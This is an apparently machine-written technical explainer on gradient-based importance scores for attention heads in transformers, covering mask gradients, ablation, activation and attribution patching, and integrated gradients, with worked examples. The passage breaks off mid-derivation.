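# Gradient-based importance scores for attention heads in transformers

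## What is an attention head, and how can its importance be measured?

An attention head is one of the parallel units that pass information between parts of a text in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A model may contain hundreds or thousands of heads, and some matter more than others. A gradient-based importance score estimates how much a head matters to a given task, using the same kind of derivatives that every training step computes. Engineers who need a smaller or faster model want these estimates to find heads they can delete. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, want them to find the heads behind a particular behaviour, such as recalling a fact.

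### From token vectors to head outputs

A transformer first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so at any depth a token's vector is the original plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A layer usually has two parts, an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so only attention lets one token's vector influence another's.

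Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and gave heads the form they still largely have. Take one head $h$ in one layer, and let $x_t$ be the vector of the token at position $t$. Leaving aside normalisation, position information and bias terms, the head multiplies $x_t$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t.$$

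The dot product of the query at position $t$ with the key at position $j$ measures how well the two match. The head divides these products by the square root of $d_h$, the length of the query vector, and a softmax function turns them into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_t^\top k_{j'}/\sqrt{d_h})}.$$

The head's output at position $t$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight: $o_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j} v_j$. In a model that generates text, $j$ runs only over positions up to $t$. In BERT, a 2018 model used in much of the early work on head scores, $j$ runs over the whole text.

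Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d_h}$ because they suspected that large values of $d_h$ produce large dot products, which push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small.

For example, GPT-2 small, an early language model, should complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some of its heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran 500 such prompts and found that the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention weight on the correct name.

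All $H$ heads in a layer work in parallel on the same input. The usual description is that the layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the long vector by one more matrix, the output projection $W_O$. But one can cut $W_O$ into blocks, one per head, and then the layer's output is a plain sum:

$$\text{Attn}(x_t) = W_O^{(1)} o_t^{(1)} + W_O^{(2)} o_t^{(2)} + \dots + W_O^{(H)} o_t^{(H)}.$$

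The two forms are exactly equal. Elhage and colleagues point out that joining the outputs first only makes the matrix multiplication more efficient. The sum is more useful here because it gives each head its own term in the residual stream. Removing a head leaves the other heads in its layer unchanged, and any further changes happen in later layers.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a mask variable $\xi_h$ in front of each term:

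$$\text{Attn}(x_t) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\, W_O^{(h)} o_t^{(h)}.$$

The model is unchanged when every $\xi_h$ is 1, and setting one $\xi_h$ to 0 removes head $h$. Because the output projection is linear, multiplying the head's output by the mask before or after the projection gives the same result. Michel and colleagues set their masks only to 0 or 1, but the formula is also defined for every value in between, so one can differentiate it with respect to $\xi_h$.

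The word "head" is less clear-cut in many recent models, which use grouped-query attention. The heads in a layer are divided into groups, and each head has its own queries but shares one set of keys and values with the rest of its group. Go and Park (2026) report in *PeekKV* that most open-weight models now use this design, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. It saves memory, because a model generating text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) gives typical proportions: a model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 query heads per layer sharing 8 sets of keys and values, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 sharing 4.

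In such a model, "head" means query head, and removing one means removing its queries and its slice of the output projection. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, zeroes the head's rows in the query matrix and its columns in $W_O$, and checks that the shared key and value matrices have not changed. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, zero the head's slice of the input to the output projection at every token position, which has the same effect on the model's output. Pruning a query head saves less than it used to, because it removes only two of the head's four matrices. The keys and values stay until every head in the group has been pruned.

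### Taking a head out, or swapping its output

Attention weights alone don't establish a head's importance, because they show where its output comes from but not whether that output changes the prediction. Pinier and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B sequences such as AAABAAA and asked for the next symbol. Many heads concentrated their attention on the odd one out, the B, which is also where people look. Removing the 800 heads, out of 5,120, that showed this kind of pattern most strongly lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 heads at random typically lowered it to below 50%.

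We therefore have to intervene, which requires a measure of the model's performance. The usual choice is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over the tokens of interest. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Mishra defines a head's importance as the rise in this loss when the head's contribution is removed. Interpretability researchers often prefer the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for a right and a wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend it because measuring probabilities can miss heads that push the model away from the right answer.

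**Zero ablation** sets the head's output to zero to test whether the model does worse on this data without the head. This is the right test for someone who intends to delete the head. It is harsher than it looks, because later layers have only ever received inputs to which this head had added something. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing even an irrelevant head can give relevant later components unfamiliar inputs. In its experiments, a submodel built with zero ablation had to keep more components to perform well.

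**Mean ablation** replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how this differs from zero ablation by splitting the output into a fixed average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the model needs what the head computes about the particular input. A head that added the same vector to every text could score high under zero ablation but would score zero under mean ablation. Mean ablation disrupts the model less, but it isn't always more informative. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

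**Activation patching** replaces a head's output with the output the same head produced on a different input. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the heads' outputs. The second uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one head's output with the stored one. If this raises the logit of "Paris" relative to that of "Rome", the head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda scale the increase so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean run's result. If the logit difference ("Paris" minus "Rome") is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 after patching, the head scores 0.25.

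Comparing two prompts measures something narrower than ablation does. It leaves out everything the prompts have in common, including heads that are essential to both, such as those that detect that the answer should be a city.

Patching can also run the other way, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a head is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary. If the model needs both heads at once, corrupting either one removes the answer, and restoring only one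 doesn't bring it back. A head's "importance" is therefore ambiguous unless the intervention is stated, and the same is true of a gradient score that approximates an intervention.

### What it costs

Ablation and patching are direct but slow, because every head needs its own run of the model (a forward pass) on every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses this count in its compute estimates.

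Gradients avoid the repetition. The derivative of the loss with respect to a mask variable is a slope. If it is −0.03 at $\xi_h = 1$, then turning the head down by one per cent raises the loss by about 0.0003. A gradient is a collection of such slopes for many quantities, and the backward pass computes it. The software runs the model forward once, keeps the intermediate values, then works back from the loss through the layers, applying the chain rule at each step. This gives the slope of the loss with respect to every head's output. During training, an optimiser uses the slopes to adjust the weights, but scoring heads only requires recording the slopes, so the weights stay fixed.

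The mask-gradient score of Michel and colleagues is the average absolute gradient with respect to $\xi_h$. AttAttr (Hao and colleagues, 2021) uses gradients with respect to the attention weights instead. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at a head's output by the change that activation patching would make there. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together (*AtP*, 2024).

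| Method, for 1,024 heads | One prompt | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, head by head | 1,025 forward | 205,000 forward |
| Activation patching, head by head | 1,026 forward | 205,200 forward |
| Mask gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 200 forward, 200 backward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 400 forward, 200 backward |

The extra one or two passes in the first two rows are the unaltered runs. Mean ablation takes as many passes as zero ablation, plus those needed to find the averages. A backward pass takes one to two times the arithmetic of a forward pass, so zero ablation takes about 340 to 510 times as much arithmetic as the mask gradient. Removing a head in layer 20 leaves layers 1 to 19 unchanged, so storing and reusing their results roughly halves the work of ablation, but it still takes more than a hundred times as much arithmetic as the gradient. The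 gap widens if each head is patched separately at each position, which takes 102,400 runs for a 100-token prompt, while the same backward pass already contains the slopes for every position. Ablating every pair of heads would take 523,776 runs per prompt, but a single gradient can't replace those runs because it treats heads one at a time.

The gradient only estimates the effect of removing a head. The slope at $\xi_h = 1$ predicts the loss at $\xi_h = 0$ exactly only if the loss is linear in between, which nothing in a transformer guarantees. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) notes that exact patching is accurate but needs a separate intervention for every component, while the gradient covers all components at once but does not account for the loss's curvature.

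### When two rankings agree

To check a gradient score, one compares it with the results of an intervention across all heads, using one of several measures. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers fit a straight line. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of their ranks. Kendall correlation is the share of head pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All three run from −1 to 1. Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-ranked heads in one list that are also among the $k$ highest-ranked in the other.

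These can disagree badly. Here is an invented model with six heads:

| Head | Effect by patching | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| F | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 and the top-2 overlap is 100%, but Spearman is only 0.43 and Kendall 0.20 because the estimate ranks the four small heads in reverse order. Their order barely affects Pearson because their scores are small compared with those of A and B. Spearman and Kendall use only ranks, so a swap between the two lowest heads reduces them as much as a swap between the two highest.

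Real models behave like this too. On Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues compared attribution patching with full activation patching and found a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and a Spearman correlation of 0.60. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads and 91% of their top 150. This is excellent agreement for finding the heads that drive the task, but less reassuring for deleting heads from the bottom of the list up. The order at the bottom may not matter much, though, if the effects there are all close to zero.

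Pearson correlation has its own weakness, which is that it ignores the scale of the estimates. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) takes a Pearson correlation of 0.946, in a robot-control model, as a sign that attribution patching closely matches the magnitude of the true effects. That is a little generous, since halving every estimate would not change the correlation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang instead report the mean absolute error, which is sensitive to scale.

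Kendall correlations look low to readers used to Pearson correlations. Zhang and Wang found Kendall correlations between 0.35 and 0.72 for attribution patching against activation patching, depending on the model and task. Barring ties, this means the two methods rank roughly 68% to 86% of all pairs of heads in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Overlap between two selections of heads should also be compared with chance. Two random selections of 20 heads out of 1,024 share 0.4 heads on average, so sharing 19 is strong evidence of agreement, but two random selections of half the heads in a model already share 50% of their heads on average.

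## How does the gradient of a head mask score a head?

If $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on a text $x$, the mask-gradient score that Michel and colleagues give to head $h$ is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

All the masks stay at 1, so the derivative is computed on the intact model. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over texts from the task, which in practice are the training data or part of it.

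### From the mask to a dot product

Nobody has to build the mask into the model, because the chain rule expresses the derivative in quantities that a forward and a backward pass compute anyway. Let $a_t = W_O^{(h)} o_t^{(h)}$ be the head's output at position $t$ after the output projection, which is the term that the mask multiplies. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention layer's output at that position. Raising $\xi_h$ by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon\, a_t$ to the layer's output, and this changes the loss by $\epsilon\, a_t^\top g_t$. The same mask acts at every position of the text, so the contributions add up:

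$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_t a_t^\top g_t.$$

Michel and colleagues write the whole sum as one dot product between the head's output, $\text{Att}_h(x)$, and the gradient with respect to that output:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|.$$

A head scores high when it adds a long vector in a direction the loss is sensitive to. It scores zero if it adds nothing or if its output is always perpendicular to the gradient. Contributions from different positions in a text can also cancel, because the absolute value comes after the sum over $t$.

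The dot product of the head's output before the projection with the gradient at that point gives the same number, since $(W_O o)^\top g = o^\top (W_O^\top g)$. After the projection, though, the layer's output is a sum over heads, so $g_t$ is the same for every head in the layer, and their scores differ only because their outputs differ.

### A first-order estimate of zero ablation

Write $\ell(\xi)$ for the loss on one text as a function of this head's mask, with all the other masks at 1. Zero ablation changes the loss by $\ell(0) - \ell(1)$. Taylor's theorem expands this around the intact model:

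$$\ell(0) - \ell(1) = -\ell'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell''(c) \quad \text{for some } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Dropping the curvature term leaves $-\ell'(1)$, minus the mask derivative, as the estimated effect of removing the head. A negative derivative means the head is helping. This estimate applies only to zero ablation. For mean ablation, the estimate is the dot product of the gradient with respect to the head's output and the difference between the average output and the actual output. Attribution patching replaces the average output with the head's output on another prompt.

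Here is a made-up head on two inputs, with one position each and outputs of two components:

| Input | Head output | Gradient | Mask derivative | Estimated change in loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3 | +0.3 |

The signed mean of the derivatives is −0.1, so removing the head should raise the average loss by 0.1. The mean absolute value is 0.2, so removal should move the loss on a typical input up or down by 0.2. $I_h$ is the mean absolute value, so it does not estimate the rise in average loss, and it gives the same score to a head that always hurts as to one that always helps by the same amount. Michel and colleagues did find some harmful heads, whose removal improved a translation model.

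The absolute value of a mean can't exceed the mean of the absolute values, so a low $I_h$ guarantees, to first order, that removing the head barely changes the average loss. A high $I_h$ doesn't guarantee a large change, so the score is safer for choosing heads to delete than for arguing that a head is useful.

### Why not keep the sign?

The idea of differentiating a gate is about thirty years older than its use on attention heads. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky put a coefficient $\alpha_i$ on the output of each unit in a small neural network and defined the unit's relevance as the error at $\alpha_i = 0$ minus the error at $\alpha_i = 1$. To avoid a pass through the training set for every unit, they approximated this difference by $-\partial E/\partial \alpha_i$ at $\alpha_i = 1$, where $E$ is the error. This is the mask derivative with its sign kept. In one test, only one of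 four inputs was necessary, and removing it raised the error by 5.36. The estimate for that input was 0.46, less than a tenth of the true increase, but this was still enough to identify it because the estimates for the other three were all within 0.03 of zero.

Mozer and Smolensky also found that the choice of error function can distort the scores. They trained a network in which one hidden unit handled a rule covering 15 of the 16 possible inputs and another handled the single exception. With absolute error, the average relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the values were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception looked more important than the rule. The slope of squared error shrinks towards zero on cases the network already gets right, which were mostly the cases covered by the rule. A language model's loss has a similar weakness because its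 slope with respect to the correct token's logit is the predicted probability minus 1, which is close to zero when the model is confident and right.

A more basic objection came from Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1990 method for deleting single weights. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in the training error $E$ on deleting it, and expanded the effect of changing the weights $u_i$ by $\delta u_i$ as

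$$\delta E \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial E}{\partial u_i}\,\delta u_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j,$$

where the $h_{ij}$ are second derivatives. Training ends near a minimum, where the slopes are zero, so they dropped the first sum. They also dropped the last sum, which describes how deletions interact, because their network of about 2,600 weights already had some 6.5 million such terms. The middle sum gives weight $k$ the saliency $h_{kk}u_k^2/2$. The predicted error tracked the actual error until they had deleted about 30% of the weights. Beyond that the neglected interactions were one of the reasons it fell short, and any score that treats heads one at a time neglects them too.

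So Le Cun and colleagues threw away the very term on which the mask-gradient score depends. Their argument carries over to heads exactly. Multiplying a head's output by $\xi_h$ has the same effect as multiplying its block of the output projection by $\xi_h$, so

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

where the $W_{ij}$ are the entries of $W_O^{(h)}$. If training has reached a minimum of the average loss, the average of each $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial W_{ij}$ is zero, and the signed mean of the mask derivative is zero for every head, however much the model depends on it. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, and the scoring texts may differ from the training texts, so the signed mean is rarely exactly zero. But what remains of it reflects those accidents at least as much as the head's importance.

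The slopes on individual examples don't vanish at a minimum, however. They only cancel. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, built their criterion on this fact. They were deleting feature maps, the output channels of image networks, and multiplied each map's activations by the gradient, averaged the products over the map, and took the absolute value for each image before averaging over images. If $y$ is the first-order term for one image and is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

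$$\mathbb{E}|y| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

The score then measures how widely the slope varies between examples. Molchanov and colleagues also tested two exact versions of the deletion test, one that keeps the sign of the loss change and one that takes its absolute value. They reported better accuracy when pruning by the absolute value. Their implementation of Optimal Brain Damage estimated saliency 30 times slower than their own criterion, though they note that a better implementation could be only 50% slower.

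Michel and colleagues describe their score as equivalent to this criterion, and they found the absolute value "crucial" for stopping examples with large positive and negative contributions from cancelling out. The two differ slightly because the earlier criterion averages over the elements of a feature map, while the head score sums over positions, so long texts can contribute more to the score.

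Statistics partly explains why the spread of a head's mask derivatives is related to the effect of removing the head. If the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data, the mean squared derivative of the log loss equals its mean curvature (both are the Fisher information). At a minimum of the average loss, the first-order term averages to zero, so to second order, removing a head raises the average loss by half the mean squared mask derivative. If the derivatives are also normally distributed, ranking heads by mean absolute value gives the same order as ranking them by mean square. In this idealised case, $I_h$ therefore ranks heads as Optimal Brain Damage would if applied to the masks.

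All of this assumes that higher-order terms are small all the way from $\xi_h = 1$ to $\xi_h = 0$. Molchanov and colleagues neglected their remainder mostly because computing it took a lot of computation, but also because the ReLU activation function, which is made of two straight pieces, encourages a smaller second-order term. The ReLU argument is weaker for a transformer, where a head's output passes through normalisation and then through the softmax of every later layer. A follow-up on image networks, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), offers first-order and second-order versions of the criterion and reports a correlation above 93% with a reliable estimate of the true contribution. This is encouraging for the Taylor approach, but the paper scored neurons and filters rather than attention heads.

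### What goes wrong in a batch

Software usually processes several texts at once and returns the gradient of their average loss. In the two-input example, this gradient is −0.1. Taking its absolute value gives 0.1 instead of 0.2, because the two inputs' gradients have already partly cancelled and can't be recovered from the average.

Larger batches make this worse, and they shrink some scores more than others. Suppose head A has a derivative of +1 or −1 at random, and head B always has −0.2. If each text is scored separately, A scores 1 and B scores 0.2. With batches of 64, A typically scores about 0.1 and B still scores 0.2, so B now ranks above A. As batches grow, the score moves from the mean of the absolute derivatives towards the absolute value of the mean derivative, which is close to zero in a well-trained model.

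This is an easy mistake to make with public code. Hugging Face's *run bertology*, a script partly adapted from the code of Michel's team, adds up the absolute gradient of a single mask shared by the whole batch. Its default batch size of 1 avoids the mistake, but a user who raises it to save time changes the score without warning. A user of the company's forum reported a second problem in the post *BERTology compute_heads_importance without zero grad*. The script never resets the mask's gradient between steps, and PyTorch, the library it uses, adds each new gradient to the old one. The script therefore takes absolute values of a running total, which makes a head's score depend on the order of the texts, as it shouldn't. On the two inputs above it would record 0.1 and then |0.1 − 0.3| = 0.2, an average of 0.15. In the opposite order it would record 0.3 and 0.2, an average of 0.25.

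To fix the problem with large batches, one can give each text its own copy of the mask and sum the losses instead of averaging them. A single backward pass then computes a separate derivative for each text and head.

### Normalising by layer

Raw scores differ in scale from layer to layer. On the advice of Molchanov and colleagues, Michel and colleagues divide each score by the Euclidean length of its layer's list of scores:

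$$\hat{I}_h = \frac{I_h}{\sqrt{\sum_{h'} I_{h'}^2}},$$

where $h'$ runs over the heads in the same layer. The order within a layer stays the same, but the order across layers can change a lot. Take one layer with raw scores 0.4 and 0.3, and another with 0.04 and 0.03. Both become 0.8 and 0.6. Pruning by raw score would empty the second layer before touching the first, while pruning by normalised score takes the weaker head from each.

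That protects a layer whose gradients just happen to be small. But if the second layer really does matter ten times less, normalisation hides the difference, and the result no longer estimates a change in loss. It also makes a head's score depend on the other heads in its layer. Sixteen equally important heads get 0.25 each, while a head with a tiny raw score can get nearly 1 if the others' raw scores are much smaller still.

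Hugging Face's script then rescales all the scores so that the lowest in the model is 0 and the highest is 1. This doesn't change the ranking, but a score of 0 now means that a head scored lowest, not that it has no effect.

### The algorithm

```
input: trained model with L layers of H heads, texts, loss function

total = L x H table of zeros
for each text x:
    mask = L x H table of ones          # new each time, no old gradient
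    loss = run the model on x with this mask
    D    = gradient of loss with respect to mask
    total = total + |D|                 # absolute value for this text alone

score = total / number of texts

for each layer l:                       # optional
    length = square root of (sum over h of score[l, h]^2)
    score[l] = score[l] / length

return score
```

Pruning removes the lowest-scoring heads in the table first. The script recomputes the scores after each round of removals because removing any head changes the gradients of the remaining heads.

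### Variants in recent use

**The signed gate gradient** keeps the sign and scores heads for a single predicted token. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, study models that answer questions about images, and use the score to map which heads contribute to a particular word. They put a gate $g_h$ on each head, set it to 1, and compute

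$$S_h = \frac{\partial}{\partial g_h}\bigl[-\log P(\text{target token})\bigr].$$

$S_h$ is negative when the head supports the token and positive when it works against it. The sign is informative because the score uses only one token, so scores can't cancel out in an average. To rank heads, the method divides $|S_h|$ by its sum over the layer or the whole model.

Up to its sign, $S_h$ is the first-order estimate of the effect of removing a head. It should be more accurate for small adjustments, because the curvature term it ignores grows with the square of the change in the mask. Lu and colleagues amplify selected heads by factors of 1.16 to 1.40, though they choose the heads by their attention to image tokens and their depth, not by this gradient. A factor of 1.2 changes the mask by 0.2, while removal changes it by 1, so the curvature term is about 4% of what it is for removal.

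According to the supplement's equations, the method splits the layer's output into $H$ equal slices after the output projection and puts one gate on each. The projection has already mixed the heads, so every slice contains contributions from all of them, and a gate measures the effect of deleting a block of coordinates rather than a head. The paper's amplification step scales the heads before the projection, where each slice belongs to one head. If the gates were moved there, $S_h$ would be a proper estimate of the effect of removing head $h$.

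**The gradient without the activation** leaves out the head's output. Do, Saran and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning for Performance*, classify idioms and metaphors in Konkani, a language of western India, with a multilingual version of BERT (mBERT). They cite the score of Michel's team and describe theirs as sensitivity to a head's removal, but the formula is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{h}^{(h)}}\right|,$$

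the average absolute gradient with respect to the head's output $\mathbf{h}^{(h)}$. In the two-input example, the absolute gradients average 0.2 over the components for the first input and 0.15 for the second, so the score is 0.175. Doubling the head's output while the gradients stay the same doubles the mask-gradient score to 0.4 and leaves this one at 0.175. It measures how much the loss would react if someone added a small vector to the head's output, and a head that outputs nothing at all can score high. If one took the gradient after the output projection, every head in a layer would get the same score. This variant does not estimate removal.

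Do and colleagues pruned the heads that scored exactly zero, which were 12 of the 144 for both tasks. It is strange for an average of absolute values over a whole dataset to be exactly zero. There would be exactly 12 zeros if the scores were rescaled within each of the 12 layers so that the lowest head became 0, or if the gradient never reached one layer of 12 heads. In either case, a zero would not show that a head was useless. Accuracy on metaphors fell from 0.88 to 0.78 without these heads, although that is a difference of about four sentences in a test set of 40.

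**Greedy-Gnorm** moves furthest from the original. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, differentiate with respect to the head's weights instead of its output, and they replace the loss with the length of the model's output vector, such as its logits. If $F_n(X)$ is the output on text $X$ after $n$ removals, the query factor for head $h$ is

$$G_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_X\left\|\frac{\partial \|F_n(X)\|}{\partial W_Q^{(h)}}\right\|,$$

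with $G_K$ and $G_V$ defined in the same way for the key and value matrices. The score is the product

$$S_n(h) = G_Q(h)\, G_K(h)\, G_V(h).$$

The algorithm removes the head with the lowest product, recomputes all the gradients and repeats. For a 144-head BERT, ranking every head takes 144 rounds of backward passes over the scoring texts.

One of the three factors, the value factor, is related to the effect of removing the head. A head's output is proportional to its value matrix (leaving aside bias terms), so scaling $W_V$ is the same as scaling the mask. If the gradients were taken of the loss instead of the output length, the mask derivative would equal the sum of the entries of $W_V$ times their gradients, and it could not exceed the length of $W_V$ times the length of its gradient. Multiplying by the query and key factors breaks this relation. For example, if a head always puts nearly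 all its attention on the previous token, its softmax is saturated, so small changes to the queries and keys barely change its output. $G_Q$ and $G_K$ are then close to zero, and so is the product of the three factors, even if the model depends on what the head copies. Greedy-Gnorm would tend to delete such a head early.

The length of the output vector is also a doubtful target. If two labels both have a logit of 2, moving one to 2.1 and the other to 1.9 decides the prediction, but the length of the logit vector only goes from 2.828 to 2.832. To first order, it doesn't change. Guo and Sheridan note that any differentiable quantity, including the task loss, could replace the length. Even with the task loss as the target, the product of three gradient lengths would not estimate a change in loss.

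A score can rank heads usefully even if it doesn't estimate the effect of removing them, and experiments can test whether it does. Guo and Sheridan compare Greedy-Gnorm with random pruning, with attention entropy (how evenly a head spreads its attention) and with reversed versions of the Greedy-Gnorm and entropy rankings, but not with the mask-gradient score. They also compute the entropy ranking only once but recompute the Greedy-Gnorm ranking after every removal, so some of Greedy-Gnorm's advantage may come from the recomputation rather than the product.

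## How do integrated gradients over attention weights score a head?

The mask-gradient score relies on a single slope, which misleads when the output is flat near the intact model and falls only further away. Integrated gradients, a general attribution method for neural networks, instead averages the slope over the whole distance.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed it to divide a prediction among a network's input features, such as the pixels of an image. They compare the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that contains no signal, for example a black image, and move from one to the other in a straight line. If $F$ is the network's output, feature $i$ gets

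$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + s(x - x')\bigr)\,ds.$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a function that equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond it. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The slope at 2 is zero, so the plain gradient gives the feature no credit. Integrated gradients multiply the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 1/2, by the change in input, 2, and so give the feature credit for the full rise of 1.

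This is a case of a general property called completeness, which means that the attributions of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. By the chain rule, multiplying each feature's slope by the difference between its values in $x$ and $x'$, then adding the products, gives the rate at which $F$ changes at each point on the path. Integrating that rate gives the total change. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and completeness provides a check on that approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

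Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features. Any path that leads steadily from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness, and different paths can divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four corrected sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. The straight line is therefore a well-motivated choice, but someone who rejects one of the conditions can reasonably divide the credit in another way.

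### From pixels to attention weights

AttAttr, which Hao, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Self-Attention Attribution*, treats the attention weights of one layer as the features. Head $h$ has a table $A_h$ of weights $\alpha_{t,j}$, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it attends to. For a text of 128 tokens, that is 16,384 weights per head. Let $A$ stand for the tables of all $H$ heads in the layer. $F(A)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label when this layer uses the weights in $A$ and all later layers recompute their values from the result. The baseline is zero attention, so the path runs through $sA$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1:

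$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(sA)}{\partial A_h}\,ds \;\approx\; \frac{A_h}{m} \odot \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(\tfrac{k}{m}A)}{\partial A_h}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Hao and colleagues use $m = 20$ steps. The program multiplies every attention weight in the layer by 1/20, runs the rest of the model, and computes the gradient of the correct label's probability with respect to the weights. It repeats this at 2/20, 3/20 and so on up to the actual weights, averages the 20 gradients, and multiplies the average by $A_h$. It scales all heads in the layer together and does not scale attention in the other layers.

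The derivative has to be with respect to the scaled weights $sA$, which is easy to miss in the notation. If the code differentiates $F(sA)$ with respect to the unscaled $A$, the chain rule multiplies every term by $s$. Even for a function that is linear in the weights, the 20-step total comes to 52.5% of the correct value. A completeness check would catch this mistake.

The result has one entry for each link between two tokens. A positive entry means that the link raised the probability of the correct label. Links with large attention weights don't always get large entries. In one example, BERT correctly labelled two sentences as contradictory. One head put a lot of attention on the separator token that marks the end of each sentence, but those links got little credit. Most of the credit went to links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other.

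To get one number per head, Hao and colleagues take the largest entry in the table and average it over texts:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{t,j}\,\text{Attr}_h(A)_{t,j}\Bigr].$$

They used 200 held-out texts for each task, and found the score competitive with the mask-gradient score for pruning BERT.

### The mask derivative, averaged along a path

The two scores look different but share a common core. A head's output is $o_t = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j} v_j$, which is linear in the attention weights, so multiplying all the weights by $s$ has the same effect as setting the head's mask variable $\xi_h$ to $s$. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to one weight is $v_j^\top\, \partial F/\partial o_t$. Multiplying each derivative by its weight and adding up the whole table gives

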